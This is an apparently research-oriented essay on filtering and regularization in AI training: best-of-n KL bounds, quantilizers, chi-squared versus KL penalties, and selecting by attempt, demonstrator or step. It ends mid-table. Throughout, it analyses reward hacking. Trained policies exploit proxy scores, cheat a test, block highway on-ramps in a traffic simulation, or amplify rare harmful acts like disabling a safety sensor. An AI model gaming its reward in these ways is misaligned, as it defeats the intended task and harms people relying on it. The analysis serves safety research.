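Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one at random, favouring high scores to a degree set by a temperature. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on its KL divergence in terms of n and the temperature. The rule can still make an attempt at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, because the attempt has to appear among the n samples before it can be picked. This limit does not apply to exponential weighting of the whole base policy.

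### When the best-of-n formula overstates the change

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that ln n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n for language models. Many papers have treated it as the exact value.

Their proof places the possible answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score, giving each a stretch whose length is its base probability. Sampling an answer is then equivalent to picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost. If every stretch were vanishingly short, the formula would be exact. But a real answer covers a stretch from a to b, and best-of-n returns it whenever the rightmost point falls anywhere in that stretch, which happens with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Treating all those points as one answer discards some information.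 The amount discarded is a KL divergence multiplied by a probability, so it can't be negative, and the true figure can't exceed the formula.

The gap between the formula and the true KL divergence can be large. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong. Best-of-n returns the wrong one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the value for always giving the right answer. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats.

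The formula works well when n samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For best-of-10 with no answer likelier than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0002 nats. The formula can be much less accurate for short factual answers. When they asked the language model Gemma 9B "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at about 20 samples. They propose an estimate that uses the base model's probability of the winning answer, and it tracked the true divergence closely in their examples.

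Mroueh proves the same upper bound in a different way that also covers reward functions that give several answers the same score, and shows that the bound is exact when scores are continuous and no two answers share a score. Because the formula is an upper bound, published comparisons that used it overstated how far best-of-n had moved for the reward it gained, which made best-of-n look worse than it was.

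### The success rate sets the strength

The strength of the rule "keep only the correct answers" depends on how often the model already answers the question correctly. If it does so half the time, the filter applies 1 bit of optimization. At a success rate of 1%, the filter applies 6.6 bits, and any particular correct answer becomes 100 times as likely. A developer who uses this rule on questions of mixed difficulty applies the strongest selection to the hardest ones, probably without having decided to.

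A developer can estimate this strength by sampling answers to a question until one passes. Beirami and colleagues prove that if this takes M draws, the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/p). A pass on the first draw gives an estimate of zero, and a pass on the fourth gives 1.83 nats. Single estimates are noisy, so the developer has to average many.

The same procedure works with any score threshold, and Beirami and colleagues compare it with best-of-n. Sampling until an answer scores in the top tenth produces an answer that beats a random base answer 95% of the time. Best-of-19 has the same win rate and a lower KL divergence, 2.9 bits instead of 3.3, but it needs 19 draws, while the threshold needs ten on average. Its density ratio can also reach 19, compared with 10 for the threshold.

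### The price of the same gain

If scores are normally distributed, the top 10% of samples average 1.755 standard deviations above the base policy's mean. The table compares how much optimization several rules apply to achieve that gain (1.766 for best-of-16).

| Rule | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 2.30 | 9 | 10 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 16 |
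| Weight by the excess over a threshold | 1.87 | 6.9 | no limit |
| Exponential weighting | 1.54 | 20.8 | no limit |

Exponential weighting has the lowest KL divergence for a given gain in average score because it is the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If scores are normally distributed, it shifts the whole distribution up without changing its shape, and the KL divergence is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. Mroueh shows that if the scores' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, which exponential weighting achieves when scores are normal. At the top-10% rule's 2.30 nats, that limit is 2.15 standard deviations.

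For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical result that the expected maximum of n standard normal scores is at most √(2 ln n), which is 2.15 for n = 10. Mroueh's bound is tighter, at 1.68, and the actual expected maximum is 1.54.

The third rule in the table gives no weight to attempts less than 0.79 standard deviations above the mean and weights the rest by how far they exceed that point. It has the lowest possible chi-squared divergence for this gain. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) similarly uses chi-squared regularization to choose among a model's answers by rejection sampling, which randomly accepts or discards each sample with a probability set by a formula. Keeping the top fraction of attempts instead gives the smallest possible cap on the density ratio for the same gain.

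The ranking of the rules depends on the measure. Exponential weighting is the mildest rule in the table by KL divergence but the most severe by chi-squared divergence. The rankings differ because of attempts in the far tail. Exponential weighting makes an attempt that scores four standard deviations above the mean about 240 times as likely. Such attempts are so rare that they hardly affect the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the KL divergence, but they have a much larger effect on the average ratio, which determines the chi-squared divergence. The right measure depends on the kind of harm the designer wants to avoid.

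A finite dataset limits the damage somewhat. Among 1,000 recordings, the best would typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Exponential weighting would make it count about 60 times as much as it would without weighting, so a learner would depend heavily on a few recordings. A common estimate of the effective number of recordings divides the total by one plus the chi-squared divergence, which gives 100 for the top-10% rule and about 46 for exponential weighting.

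### Selecting data is not the same as changing behaviour

The formulas describe the selected attempts, including any luck that helped them. Suppose half the warehouse operators place items and half toss them, and the filter keeps the better half of the recordings. Some batches of goods are much easier to pack than others, so the filter favors tossing only slightly, keeping 55% of the tossing recordings and 45% of the placing recordings. The filter applies 1 bit of selection to the recordings, but a policy that imitates them tosses 55% of the time instead of 50%, a change of 0.007 bits. The other 0.993 bits came from selecting easy batches, which the policy can't do. In the two-armed bandit with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, a 1-bit filter changes the policy by less than 0.0001 bits.

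For success filtering, the chi-squared divergence of the policy equals Russo's action-influence. This is the formula for linear weighting, with each action's success rate as its score. In the tossing example, the divergence is 0.01 for the policy and 1 for the recordings.

In the same way, some of a filter's bits can go into changing the mix of questions. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers to an easy question, of which 50% are correct, and 1,000 to a hard one, of which 1% are correct. Keeping only the correct answers leaves 500 for the easy question and 10 for the hard one. That is 510 of 2,000 answers, or 1.97 bits, but 0.86 of those bits only make the easy question more common in the training set, which doesn't change how an exact imitator answers either question.

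Luck can also make the policy change by more than the number of bits would indicate. Suppose a conveyor jams in half of 10,000 packing attempts. Every attempt without a jam succeeds. After a jam, an operator can succeed only by reaching into the running machine, which happens in just five of the 5,000 jammed attempts. Keeping the successes leaves 5,005 attempts, so the filter applies 1 bit and makes no recording more than about twice as likely. But in every surviving recording with a jam, the operator reached into the machine, so an exact imitator will always reach in after a jam. It will therefore reach in on half of all attempts, about a thousand times the operators' rate of one in 2,000.

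The cap of 1/p fails here because the filter removed nearly all the jams from the data, but jams will still occur when the policy is deployed. For text generation from a fixed prompt with a consistent checker, success depends only on the text the model generates, so the cap holds exactly. But p must be the success rate on that prompt, because an average over many prompts can hide one that the model passes once in 1,000 attempts, by cheating.

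### Measuring the realized change

A developer can measure the KL divergence of a trained policy directly. The developer trains a base model on all the data and a second model on the filtered data, then records attempts by the second model and calculates the log-probability that each model gives to the actions in them. The average difference is the realized KL divergence.

On a single text prompt, perfect imitation of the correct answers would give ln(1/p). A lower value means the model has learned only part of what the filter selected for, and a higher value means training has also changed something else.

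Russo's chi-squared check needs no new attempts. The developer sets aside some successful trajectories and runs both models on every situation in them. For each possible action, the developer squares the difference between the two models' probabilities and divides by the base model's probability. The developer then adds these terms over all actions and steps and averages the totals over the trajectories. Using only the actions that occur in the trajectories would bias the result, because those actions come from the success-conditioned policy and the formula needs an average over the base policy. According to Russo, how well the measure works in large-scale training is still an open question.

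In the conveyor example, Russo's measure comes to about 1, because it weights situations by how often successful attempts visit them, and jams are rare in those attempts. This correctly predicts that the success rate will double, from 50% to 100%. On the new policy's own attempts, however, the chi-squared divergence averages about 500 and the KL divergence about 5 bits. In tasks where luck affects which situations arise, a developer therefore needs to run the new policy as well as check it against old recordings.

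The largest density ratio is the hardest to measure, because it may belong to a behaviour that no sample contains. Estimating chi-squared divergence from base attempts raises a milder form of the same problem. In the normal-score example with exponential weighting, about half of the average squared ratio comes from attempts more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one base attempt in 4,000 scores that high, so an estimate from 1,000 recorded attempts would usually be too low.

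## Theory: which limits on deviation guard against rare harms

A proxy score may fail to penalize some rare and very harmful acts. Suppose that once in a million attempts, a warehouse operator switches off a robot arm's collision sensor. The arm then moves faster and packs more items, which raises a score that counts items and ignores the risk of an accident. Any guarantee that a trained policy will seldom do this therefore has to come from a limit on how far the policy may move from the base policy. Four such limits are staying within the base policy's support, capping the density ratio, capping the chi-squared divergence and capping the KL divergence. They differ greatly in how much they allow the probability of a rare act to increase.

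### Staying within the support

The weakest limit lets the policy do only what some demonstrator did, but it doesn't restrict how often. If one operator switched off the sensor once, a policy that switches it off on every attempt is still within the support of the demonstrations. Expected harm is therefore bounded only by the harm from the worst act any demonstrator performed.

A support limit may exclude nothing for a language model, which normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make this assumption about the base model when they analyze training on human preferences in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

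Support limits make more sense in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings. The main danger there is that the learner can badly overestimate the value of an unrecorded action, which it can't test. Keeping to recorded actions avoids this error and still allows large improvements. If half-trained agents took the right action 1% of the time, a support limit lets the new policy take it every time, while a density-ratio cap of 10 limits it to 10%. But as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies*, the problem in offline reinforcement learning comes from gaps in the data, whereas reward hacking comes from a wrong reward. More recordings of operators switching off the sensor would improve the estimate of the item count but wouldn't correct the reward.

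### A cap on the density ratio

The quantilizer's cap of 1/q on the density ratio gives a short proof that hidden costs stay limited. Let b(a) and p(a) be the probabilities of act a under the base policy and the new one, and let h(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. Then

E_p[h] = Σ p(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (1/q) b(a) h(a) = (1/q) E_b[h]

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. If switching off the sensor causes a $1 million accident, and the base policy's expected loss is $1 per attempt, a top-tenth quantilizer's is at most $10. The proof holds for every cost function, so the designer doesn't need to know which acts are harmful.

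Taylor also proved that no other rule with this protection achieves a higher expected score. If a policy performs some act more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, its expected cost will exceed the bound under a cost function that assigns cost only to that act. Protection against every possible cost function therefore requires the cap. Under the cap, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score by raising the best-scoring act to 1/q times its base probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

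The bound is a multiple of the base policy's expected harm, so it is only as good as the base policy. MIRI cautions that quantilization depends strongly on how the designer specifies the base distribution. The base policy's expected harm can also be hard to measure. If 1,000 recordings contain no accident, the demonstrators' true accident rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and a bound of ten times that rate would be 3%.

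### Chi-squared and KL budgets

A limit on chi-squared divergence also bounds hidden cost, but less tightly. Let u be the density ratio p(a)/b(a), which averages 1 under the base policy. The rise in expected cost is then

E_p[h] − E_b[h] = E_b[(u − 1)(h − E_b[h])] ≤ √(χ² × variance of h)

where the variance is taken under the base policy. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as Russo's trust-region proof does. If the harm is a single event with a small base probability δ, its variance is about δ, so its probability can rise by at most about √(χ²δ).

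A limit on KL divergence is much more permissive than one on chi-squared divergence. Raising an act's probability from δ to p adds roughly p ln(p/δ) nats of KL divergence, and the logarithm grows very slowly as δ shrinks. Russo proves that under a fixed limit, the highest probability a policy can give to a rare act is proportional to √δ for chi-squared divergence but to 1/ln(1/δ) for KL divergence.

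To compare the limits fairly, we set each to its value for a filter that keeps the top 1/e² (about 13.5%) of attempts. This filter has a largest density ratio of e² (about 7.4), a chi-squared divergence of e² − 1 (about 6.4), and a KL divergence of 2 nats. For each limit, the table gives the highest probability that a rare act could reach under any policy within that limit.

| Base probability of the act | Ratio cap of 7.4 | Chi-squared budget of 6.4 | KL budget of 2 nats |
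|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.4% | 26% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.074% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 1 in a million | 0.00074% | 0.25% | 18% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000074% | 0.008% | 11% |

Under the KL budget, an act that an operator performs once in a million attempts can rise to nearly one attempt in five. Under the chi-squared budget it can reach one attempt in 400, and under the ratio cap about seven in a million. If the act causes the $1 million accident, the expected loss per attempt could rise from $1 to about $7 under the ratio cap, $2,500 under the chi-squared budget, $179,000 under the KL budget, and the full $1 million under the support limit.

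The filter uses up all three budgets, but the probability of the act is still at most seven in a million. Reporting only that a policy moved 2 nats from the base policy therefore doesn't rule out the 18% case, even though filtering could not have produced it.

### When the score also misses something good

The quantilizer bound assumes that everything missing from the score is harmful, but demonstrators also do good that nobody measures, such as noticing a mislabeled box. Carey's robust reward problem allows for both. In it, an act's true value is its proxy score plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The designer doesn't know the hidden reward but assumes that it averages at least −k under the base policy. This assumption reflects the idea that a good teacher may leave something out of the score but must then demonstrate it properly. A strategy's guarantee is its expected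 true value under the worst hidden reward that fits these assumptions.

Carey finds that the best strategy depends on whether the hidden reward has an upper or a lower limit.

| Hidden reward | Best guarantee | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Never above B | mean score of the selected acts − k/q − B(1−q)/q | quantilizer, with the best q |
| Never below −L | the larger of (highest score − L) and (mean base score − k) | full optimizer or exact imitator |
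| No limit either way | mean base score − k | exact imitator |

The first row, with B = 0, is Taylor's case. In the packing example, copying everything packs two items on average, keeping the top half packs three, and always tossing packs four. If the demonstrators cause k items' worth of hidden damage per attempt on average, copying everything guarantees 2 − k items, keeping the top half guarantees 3 − 2k, and always tossing guarantees 4 − 4k. Tossing gives the best guarantee when k is below 1/2, keeping the top half when k is between 1/2 and 1, and copying everything when k is above 1.

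When hidden benefits are possible, the filter may discard them. Suppose 90% of the demonstrators' attempts each do one item's worth of unmeasured good and the other 10% each do nine items' worth of damage, so the hidden reward averages zero. If the damaging attempts are also the highest-scoring ones, a filter that keeps the top tenth keeps only those, and the expected hidden reward drops to −9. The term B(1−q)/q accounts for this loss.

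Any strategy that takes acts outside the support has no guarantee in this case, because the demonstrations contain no information about those acts. Carey points out that this affects many algorithms that combine imitation with optimization. These algorithms choose the one act with the highest weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. When acts vary continuously, as with the exact angle of a robot's joint, each act has a base probability of zero, so always choosing one act gives an infinite density ratio.

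If the hidden reward can't fall below −L, a full optimizer can lose at most L, while an exact imitator can count on the demonstrators' average. Quantilizing falls between the two and never has a better guarantee than both. (Carey's theorem as printed says that no strategy can beat either guarantee. The proof shows only that none can beat the larger one, which is enough for his conclusion.)

If hidden reward has no limit in either direction, even the lightest filter comes with no guaranteed bound on the loss. Suppose acts A and B each make up 1% of the demonstrations, and filtering changes their shares to 1.1% and 0.9%. If A has a hidden reward of −M, B has +M and all other acts have zero, the demonstrators' average is zero and the filtered policy's is −0.002M. M can be arbitrarily large, so the loss can be too.

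### How realistic the assumptions are

An upper limit on hidden reward is plausible when the score counts most of the benefits and misses mainly side effects. Carey's pinball game fits exactly, because its hidden reward is a penalty and so never positive. Customer service scored by the number of closed cases fits less well, because patience and honest advice may be worth more than closing the case, and an aggressive filter could remove both.

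A lower limit is realistic in simulations and games, where the worst outcome is a lost game. It is harder to defend for a system with access to machinery or bank accounts, unless the designer can physically restrict what the system does.

Taken literally, the assumption of no limits is too pessimistic, because real losses are finite and the proof uses a hidden reward chosen to suit the filter. If hidden rewards span a range W, shifting a share d of the probability changes the expected hidden reward by at most d × W. The worst case therefore shrinks in proportion to the departure from imitation, but even a small departure can matter when W is enormous. Under the assumption, even an ordinary trained imitator has no guarantee, because no real model copies its demonstrators exactly.

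All of Carey's guarantees also depend on k, which the designer must estimate without knowing what the score misses. A designer who has watched many recordings may have a fair idea of how often operators break things, but for harms that show up only months later, or once in a million attempts, the estimate is little more than a guess.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can allow rare harms, and it can also fail to produce any benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the sum of true value and an error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme errors are then rare, but not rare enough for a KL penalty to discourage them.

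Suppose that under the base policy the score is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so its mean is 1.5. A score above one million then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose a new policy raises that probability to one in 100,000 but keeps the relative probabilities of scores on each side of one million the same. Scores above a million average 1.5 million, so the mean score rises by 15, to 16.5. The KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.0003 nats, because 99,999 attempts out of 100,000 follow the same distribution as before. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

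Moving the cutoff further out lets a policy reach any mean score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this in general, including for language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If true value has light tails, such a policy gains essentially none of it, however high its score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though in their theorems true value stays at the base policy's level rather than falling. Harm is also possible if hidden losses are themselves heavy-tailed under the base policy. Applying the same theorem to losses instead of scores shows that expected loss can then be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is tiny. A density-ratio cap would still limit that loss to a fixed multiple of the base level.

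Hard filtering also has the first problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyze keeping only attempts whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the surviving attempts falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. For example, a warehouse scanner might occasionally count one item thousands of times. Keeping the top half of recordings would still favor good operators, but the top ten-thousandth might be almost entirely scanner faults, with an ordinary mix of operators. The ratio cap keeps a policy trained on those recordings from being much worse than the demonstrators, but it can't make the policy better than them.

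If the error is independent and has light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising true value under both methods. Independence matters as much as the tails, however. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for middling attempts, those within one standard deviation of the average, where it has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet extreme scores come almost entirely from middling attempts with lucky noise. Attempts at the top of the middling range need the least luck, so as the threshold rises, the survivors' average true value approaches one standard deviation above the base average instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as the base average itself, but either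 way the gain from stricter filtering runs out.)

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward, but the best they found were far too improbable to exploit. A policy that produced one of them 1% of the time would have over 13 nats of KL divergence and gain roughly 0.02 in average reward. These results are evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate independence, which would explain why optimizing them too hard lowers quality even though their tails look light.

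A bounded score cannot have heavy tails, and the pass-or-fail score used in success filtering is bounded. Bounding a graded score can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits are clipped to a fixed range, which would leave it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### The case for a chi-squared penalty

A cap on the density ratio gives the strongest protection of the four, but it is difficult to enforce during ordinary reinforcement learning because the largest ratio is hard to measure. Several researchers have therefore proposed replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence.

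Laidlaw and colleagues start from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. They formalize this as a correlation r between the two rewards under the base policy. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then any policy within its support satisfies

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

This bound shows how strongly a proxy must correlate with the true reward to guarantee that filtering on the proxy won't lower the true reward. With normally distributed scores, keeping the top half raises the proxy by 0.80 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 1, and the guarantee requires a correlation above 0.60. Keeping the top tenth requires a correlation above 0.81, and keeping the top hundredth requires one above 0.96. These thresholds cover the worst true reward with a given correlation.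 The result would typically be better, and if the two rewards are jointly normal, the true gain is r times the proxy gain, however strict the filter.

The chi-squared divergence in this theorem compares how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. KL penalties for language models compare only the probabilities of actions in the situations that arise. This difference disappears for a single answer to a prompt, but over a long task, small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing with a proxy that emphasized saving money, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet the patients' glucose ended far outside the healthy range.

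Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments. In traffic control, training on the proxy with no penalty reduced the true reward from −2,280 to −57,380, as the cars learned to raise the average speed by blocking highway on-ramps. Penalizing deviation in situations and actions together improved the true reward to −1,150 with chi-squared divergence and −1,250 with KL divergence. In the insulin simulation, whether the penalty covered situations as well as actions mattered far more than which divergence it used. Both action-only penalties left the true reward slightly below the base policy's −72,600, while the broader penalties raised it to about −48,000. For a language model, where the action-only and broader penalties are equivalent, chi-squared divergence gave 16.94 and KL divergence 16.81, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs. Overall, chi-squared divergence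 had only a modest advantage. These results also use the penalty strength that gave each method its best true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't identify.

The theoretical case is stronger. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the base policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on a new policy's answers is at most ε√(1 + χ²). For a filter that keeps the top fraction q of answers, this bound equals ε/√q. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.16 for the top tenth and 0.5 for the top hundredth. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that no method of choosing among the base model's answers avoids this problem in general. For any method, there is a case in which it does worse than some policy by at least ε√C/4, where 1 + χ² for that better policy is at most C.

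Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to training on a fixed set of human preferences. They show that KL penalties are too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in what it has learned about those preferences. Guarantees for standard KL-based methods require data that cover every policy the training might consider. Their chi-squared version changes one line of a common training method. With this change, the data need to cover only the good policy the designer hopes to match, and the result is never much worse than the base policy.

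### What hard filtering caps without a penalty

Exact imitation of a hard-filtered dataset provides the strictest of these protections without any penalty term. If the designer keeps the top tenth of a language model's answers to a prompt, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely, however high its score. (In tasks involving luck, as in the conveyor example, the cap covers the recordings but not necessarily the acts of a policy trained on them.)

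KL-regularized reward maximization has no comparable limit when scores are graded. At temperature β, its optimal policy multiplies an act's odds by e for every β the act scores above the alternatives. If a one-in-a-million act scores 12.3β above everything else, its probability rises to 18%, and at 20β it rises to 99.8%. The designer chooses β, but the final probability also depends on how highly the reward model rates the worst exploit, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

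With a pass-or-fail score, the two methods differ much less. The exact optimum under a KL penalty has the same cap as filtering: passing answers become at most 1/s times as likely as they are under the base model, where s is the base model's pass rate. Actual training may stop at another policy with a similar KL divergence, and a KL budget alone doesn't prevent that policy from concentrating on a few rare answers. Imitating the filtered answers at least has a target within the cap, although an imperfect copy can miss that target.

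The cap also loosens as the filter gets stricter. If a model passes a test once in 10,000 attempts, and only by cheating, a second model that exactly imitates the passing attempts will cheat every time.

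## Theory: filtering demonstrators, whole attempts or single steps

A cap on the density ratio applies to whatever the filter ranks. The warehouse company ranked recordings, so keeping the top tenth made no recording more than ten times as common as before. It could instead have ranked operators and kept everything the best ones did, or ranked individual movements and kept the good ones from every recording. All three filters can discard the same share of the data, and ordinary behaviour cloning follows each one, but they select for different things and allow very different amounts of change.

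| Unit | What the designer ranks | What the learner imitates | Largest density ratio for a 20-step attempt, keeping the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt | the score of one attempt | every action in the surviving attempts | 2 for recordings; possibly more for the learned policy if luck matters |
| Demonstrator | a person's average score | everything the chosen people did | 2, if luck in the training recordings doesn't affect the ranking |
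| Single step | the estimated quality of one action | only the actions that pass | about 1 million |

### Whole attempts: selecting for luck

An attempt's score depends partly on events that the demonstrator didn't control. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) studies a method closely related to top-fraction cloning. A model learns which actions went with which scores, and the user then has it produce the actions that go with a high score.

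One of their examples has two actions. Suppose the safe action always scores 0.9, while the gamble scores 1 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. Demonstrators who choose each action half the time average 0.5. Only gambles score 1, so a filter that keeps only perfect scores (5% of attempts) produces a policy that always gambles and averages 0.1. If the filter instead keeps the top half of attempts, nine-tenths of those use the safe action, and a policy that copies them averages 0.82.

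Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy can fall short of the score it aims for. If each step scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of base attempts that reach the target score, and H is the number of steps. The term 1/α is the density ratio of a filter that keeps only those attempts, so luck does more damage the stricter the filter is. In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10 if a tenth of the attempts reach the target. If only a hundredth do, the bound exceeds 10 points and guarantees nothing. They prove essentially the same result for cloning the top fraction. With no randomness after the start, the shortfall disappears.

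*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives another example, in which an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or choose between two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, and the other never pays exactly 1. The demonstrators pick each option a third of the time. Of the attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the certain reward and one-third won the first gamble. A policy that imitates these attempts averages a reward of −0.17, and more data won't help.

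The gamble always wins in the selected attempts, and no policy could produce such a dataset in the real environment. Paster and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator of selected attempts reliably reaches the outcome they were selected for only if the selection doesn't change how the environment appears to behave. To fix the problem, they sort attempts into clusters that carry no information about luck and label each attempt with its cluster's average score. In the gambling task, each cluster could contain the attempts that took the same action. Their method raised the best average result from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, from 0.8 to 0.99 in the board game Connect Four, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

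These failures don't contradict Russo's guarantee, because a threshold on a graded score is a different objective from the average score. When the score is pass or fail and the pass rate is the objective, luck can slow improvement but not reverse it. Suppose one action succeeds 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the demonstrators choose the better one in only 1% of attempts. Each action then produces half the successes. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 2% to 50%, though always taking the better action would give 99%.

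### From a helpful threshold to a harmful one

Russo illustrates the effect of a threshold with a choice among 100 arms. One arm is reliable, with scores clustered around its mean of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, with most scores near 0 or 1. The base policy picks every arm equally often, so it chooses the reliable arm 1% of the time.

Weighting each attempt by its score raises the reliable arm's share to 1.8%. Keeping only attempts that score above 0.85 raises it to about 3.1%, because the reliable arm passes 80% of the time and the volatile arms about 26%. But a threshold of 0.99 cuts its share to about 0.2%, because the reliable arm passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile arms about 7%. Imitating only the attempts that pass this higher threshold would produce a worse policy than imitating every attempt.

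Russo's formula for this trade-off compares the gain in the true objective from filtering on a proxy with the gain from weighting by the true score:

gain from proxy / gain from true score = √(proxy's action-influence / true score's action-influence) × alignment

Action-influence again measures how much the actions' average outcomes vary, and alignment is the correlation between the actions' advantages on the proxy and on the true score. At a threshold of 0.85, the square root is about 3.1 and the alignment is about 0.85, so the filter gains 2.6 times as much as weighting by score. At 0.99, the square root rises to about 5.6 but the alignment is about −0.18, so the filter loses about as much as weighting by score gains. A designer who considered only how sharply the filter distinguishes between actions would choose 0.99, the harmful threshold.

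### Percentages optimize quantiles

A rule that keeps a fixed percentage of attempts has a precise objective when applied repeatedly. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) analyzes this for evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best performers in a population into the next generation. The same math applies to filtered imitation if each generation is a round of filtering, exact copying and fresh attempts.

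Let θ be the fraction of attempts that survive. Each round multiplies a behaviour's share of the population by its chance of beating the current cutoff, divided by θ, so the behaviour spreads if it beats the cutoff more than θ of the time. As such behaviours spread, the cutoff rises until only one behaviour can still clear it that often. This is the behaviour with the highest score at the (1 − θ) quantile. Keeping the top half therefore favours the highest median, and keeping the top tenth favours the highest 90th percentile. Selecting in proportion to score instead multiplies each share by the behaviour's average score, so the behaviour with the highest mean wins.

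Goschin and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a dice game. A player rolls one die repeatedly and adds up the results, but loses everything on a 4. Each strategy is to stop once the total reaches a given target. The average score is highest with a target of 17 or 18, because at 17 points the average gain from another roll equals the average loss. The median is highest with a target of 11, and the 90th percentile with a target of 42. In simulations with targets of 10, 16 and 22, keeping the top half consistently led to 10, and keeping the top tenth led to 22. Proportional selection mostly favored 16.

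Best-of-2 may never settle on one strategy in this game. A target of 16 beats a target of 10 in 53.5% of comparisons, 10 beats 22 in 54.8%, and 22 beats 16 in 50.4%, so repeatedly selecting the better of two random attempts makes each of the three strategies more common and then less common in turn.

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) extends the result to the cross-entropy method, a widely used search method that repeatedly refits a distribution to its highest-scoring samples. In the warehouse, a strict percentage rule would thus favor operators who occasionally pack a very large number of items, even if they drop the whole box on most other attempts. The paper also gives a proportional version that optimizes the mean.

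### Demonstrators: less luck, more habits

Averaging a person's score over many attempts removes much of the luck. Suppose each operator in a large crew has made ten recordings. The operators' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 items, and luck varies the score of each recording with a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, the top tenth of recordings scores about 20 items above the mean, but skill accounts for only 3.9 of them. If the designer instead ranks operators by their ten-recording averages, the top tenth are 7.4 items better than the mean in true skill. Ranking them by true skill itself would raise this only to 8.8.

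Ranking people also barely changes how the environment behaves in the recordings. A good operator's recordings still include jammed conveyors and difficult batches, so an imitator sees how that person copes with them. If the designer ranks operators on one set of recordings and trains on another, luck in the training set doesn't affect who gets chosen. The training recordings then show exactly what the chosen people would do in the real warehouse. Each person is a cluster in Paster and colleagues' terms. The density-ratio cap then applies to an exact imitator's behaviour as well as to the recordings, unlike in the conveyor example.

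The disadvantage of filtering by person is that it keeps the chosen people's bad habits along with their skill. Suppose one operator in a crew of 100 packs 10 items more than average and also wedges the safety gate open in every recording, which has no effect on the score. With the numbers above, keeping the top tenth of recordings would retain about a third of this operator's attempts and raise the share of recordings with an open gate from 1% to about 3%. Keeping the ten best operators would raise it to 10% if this operator were among them, because each of the ten would supply a tenth of the training set.

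### Why the best record may not belong to the most able

Averaging helps only with luck that varies from one attempt to the next. An operator whose station always gets small, light goods will have a high average over any number of recordings. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) model such persistent luck in *When More Selection is Worse*. Half the agents have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and performance is skill plus luck. The table gives the share of skilled agents among the top performers when luck never changes. The heavy-tailed column uses a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, in which enormous values are fairly common.

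| Share of agents selected | Skilled agents among them, normal luck | Skilled agents among them, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
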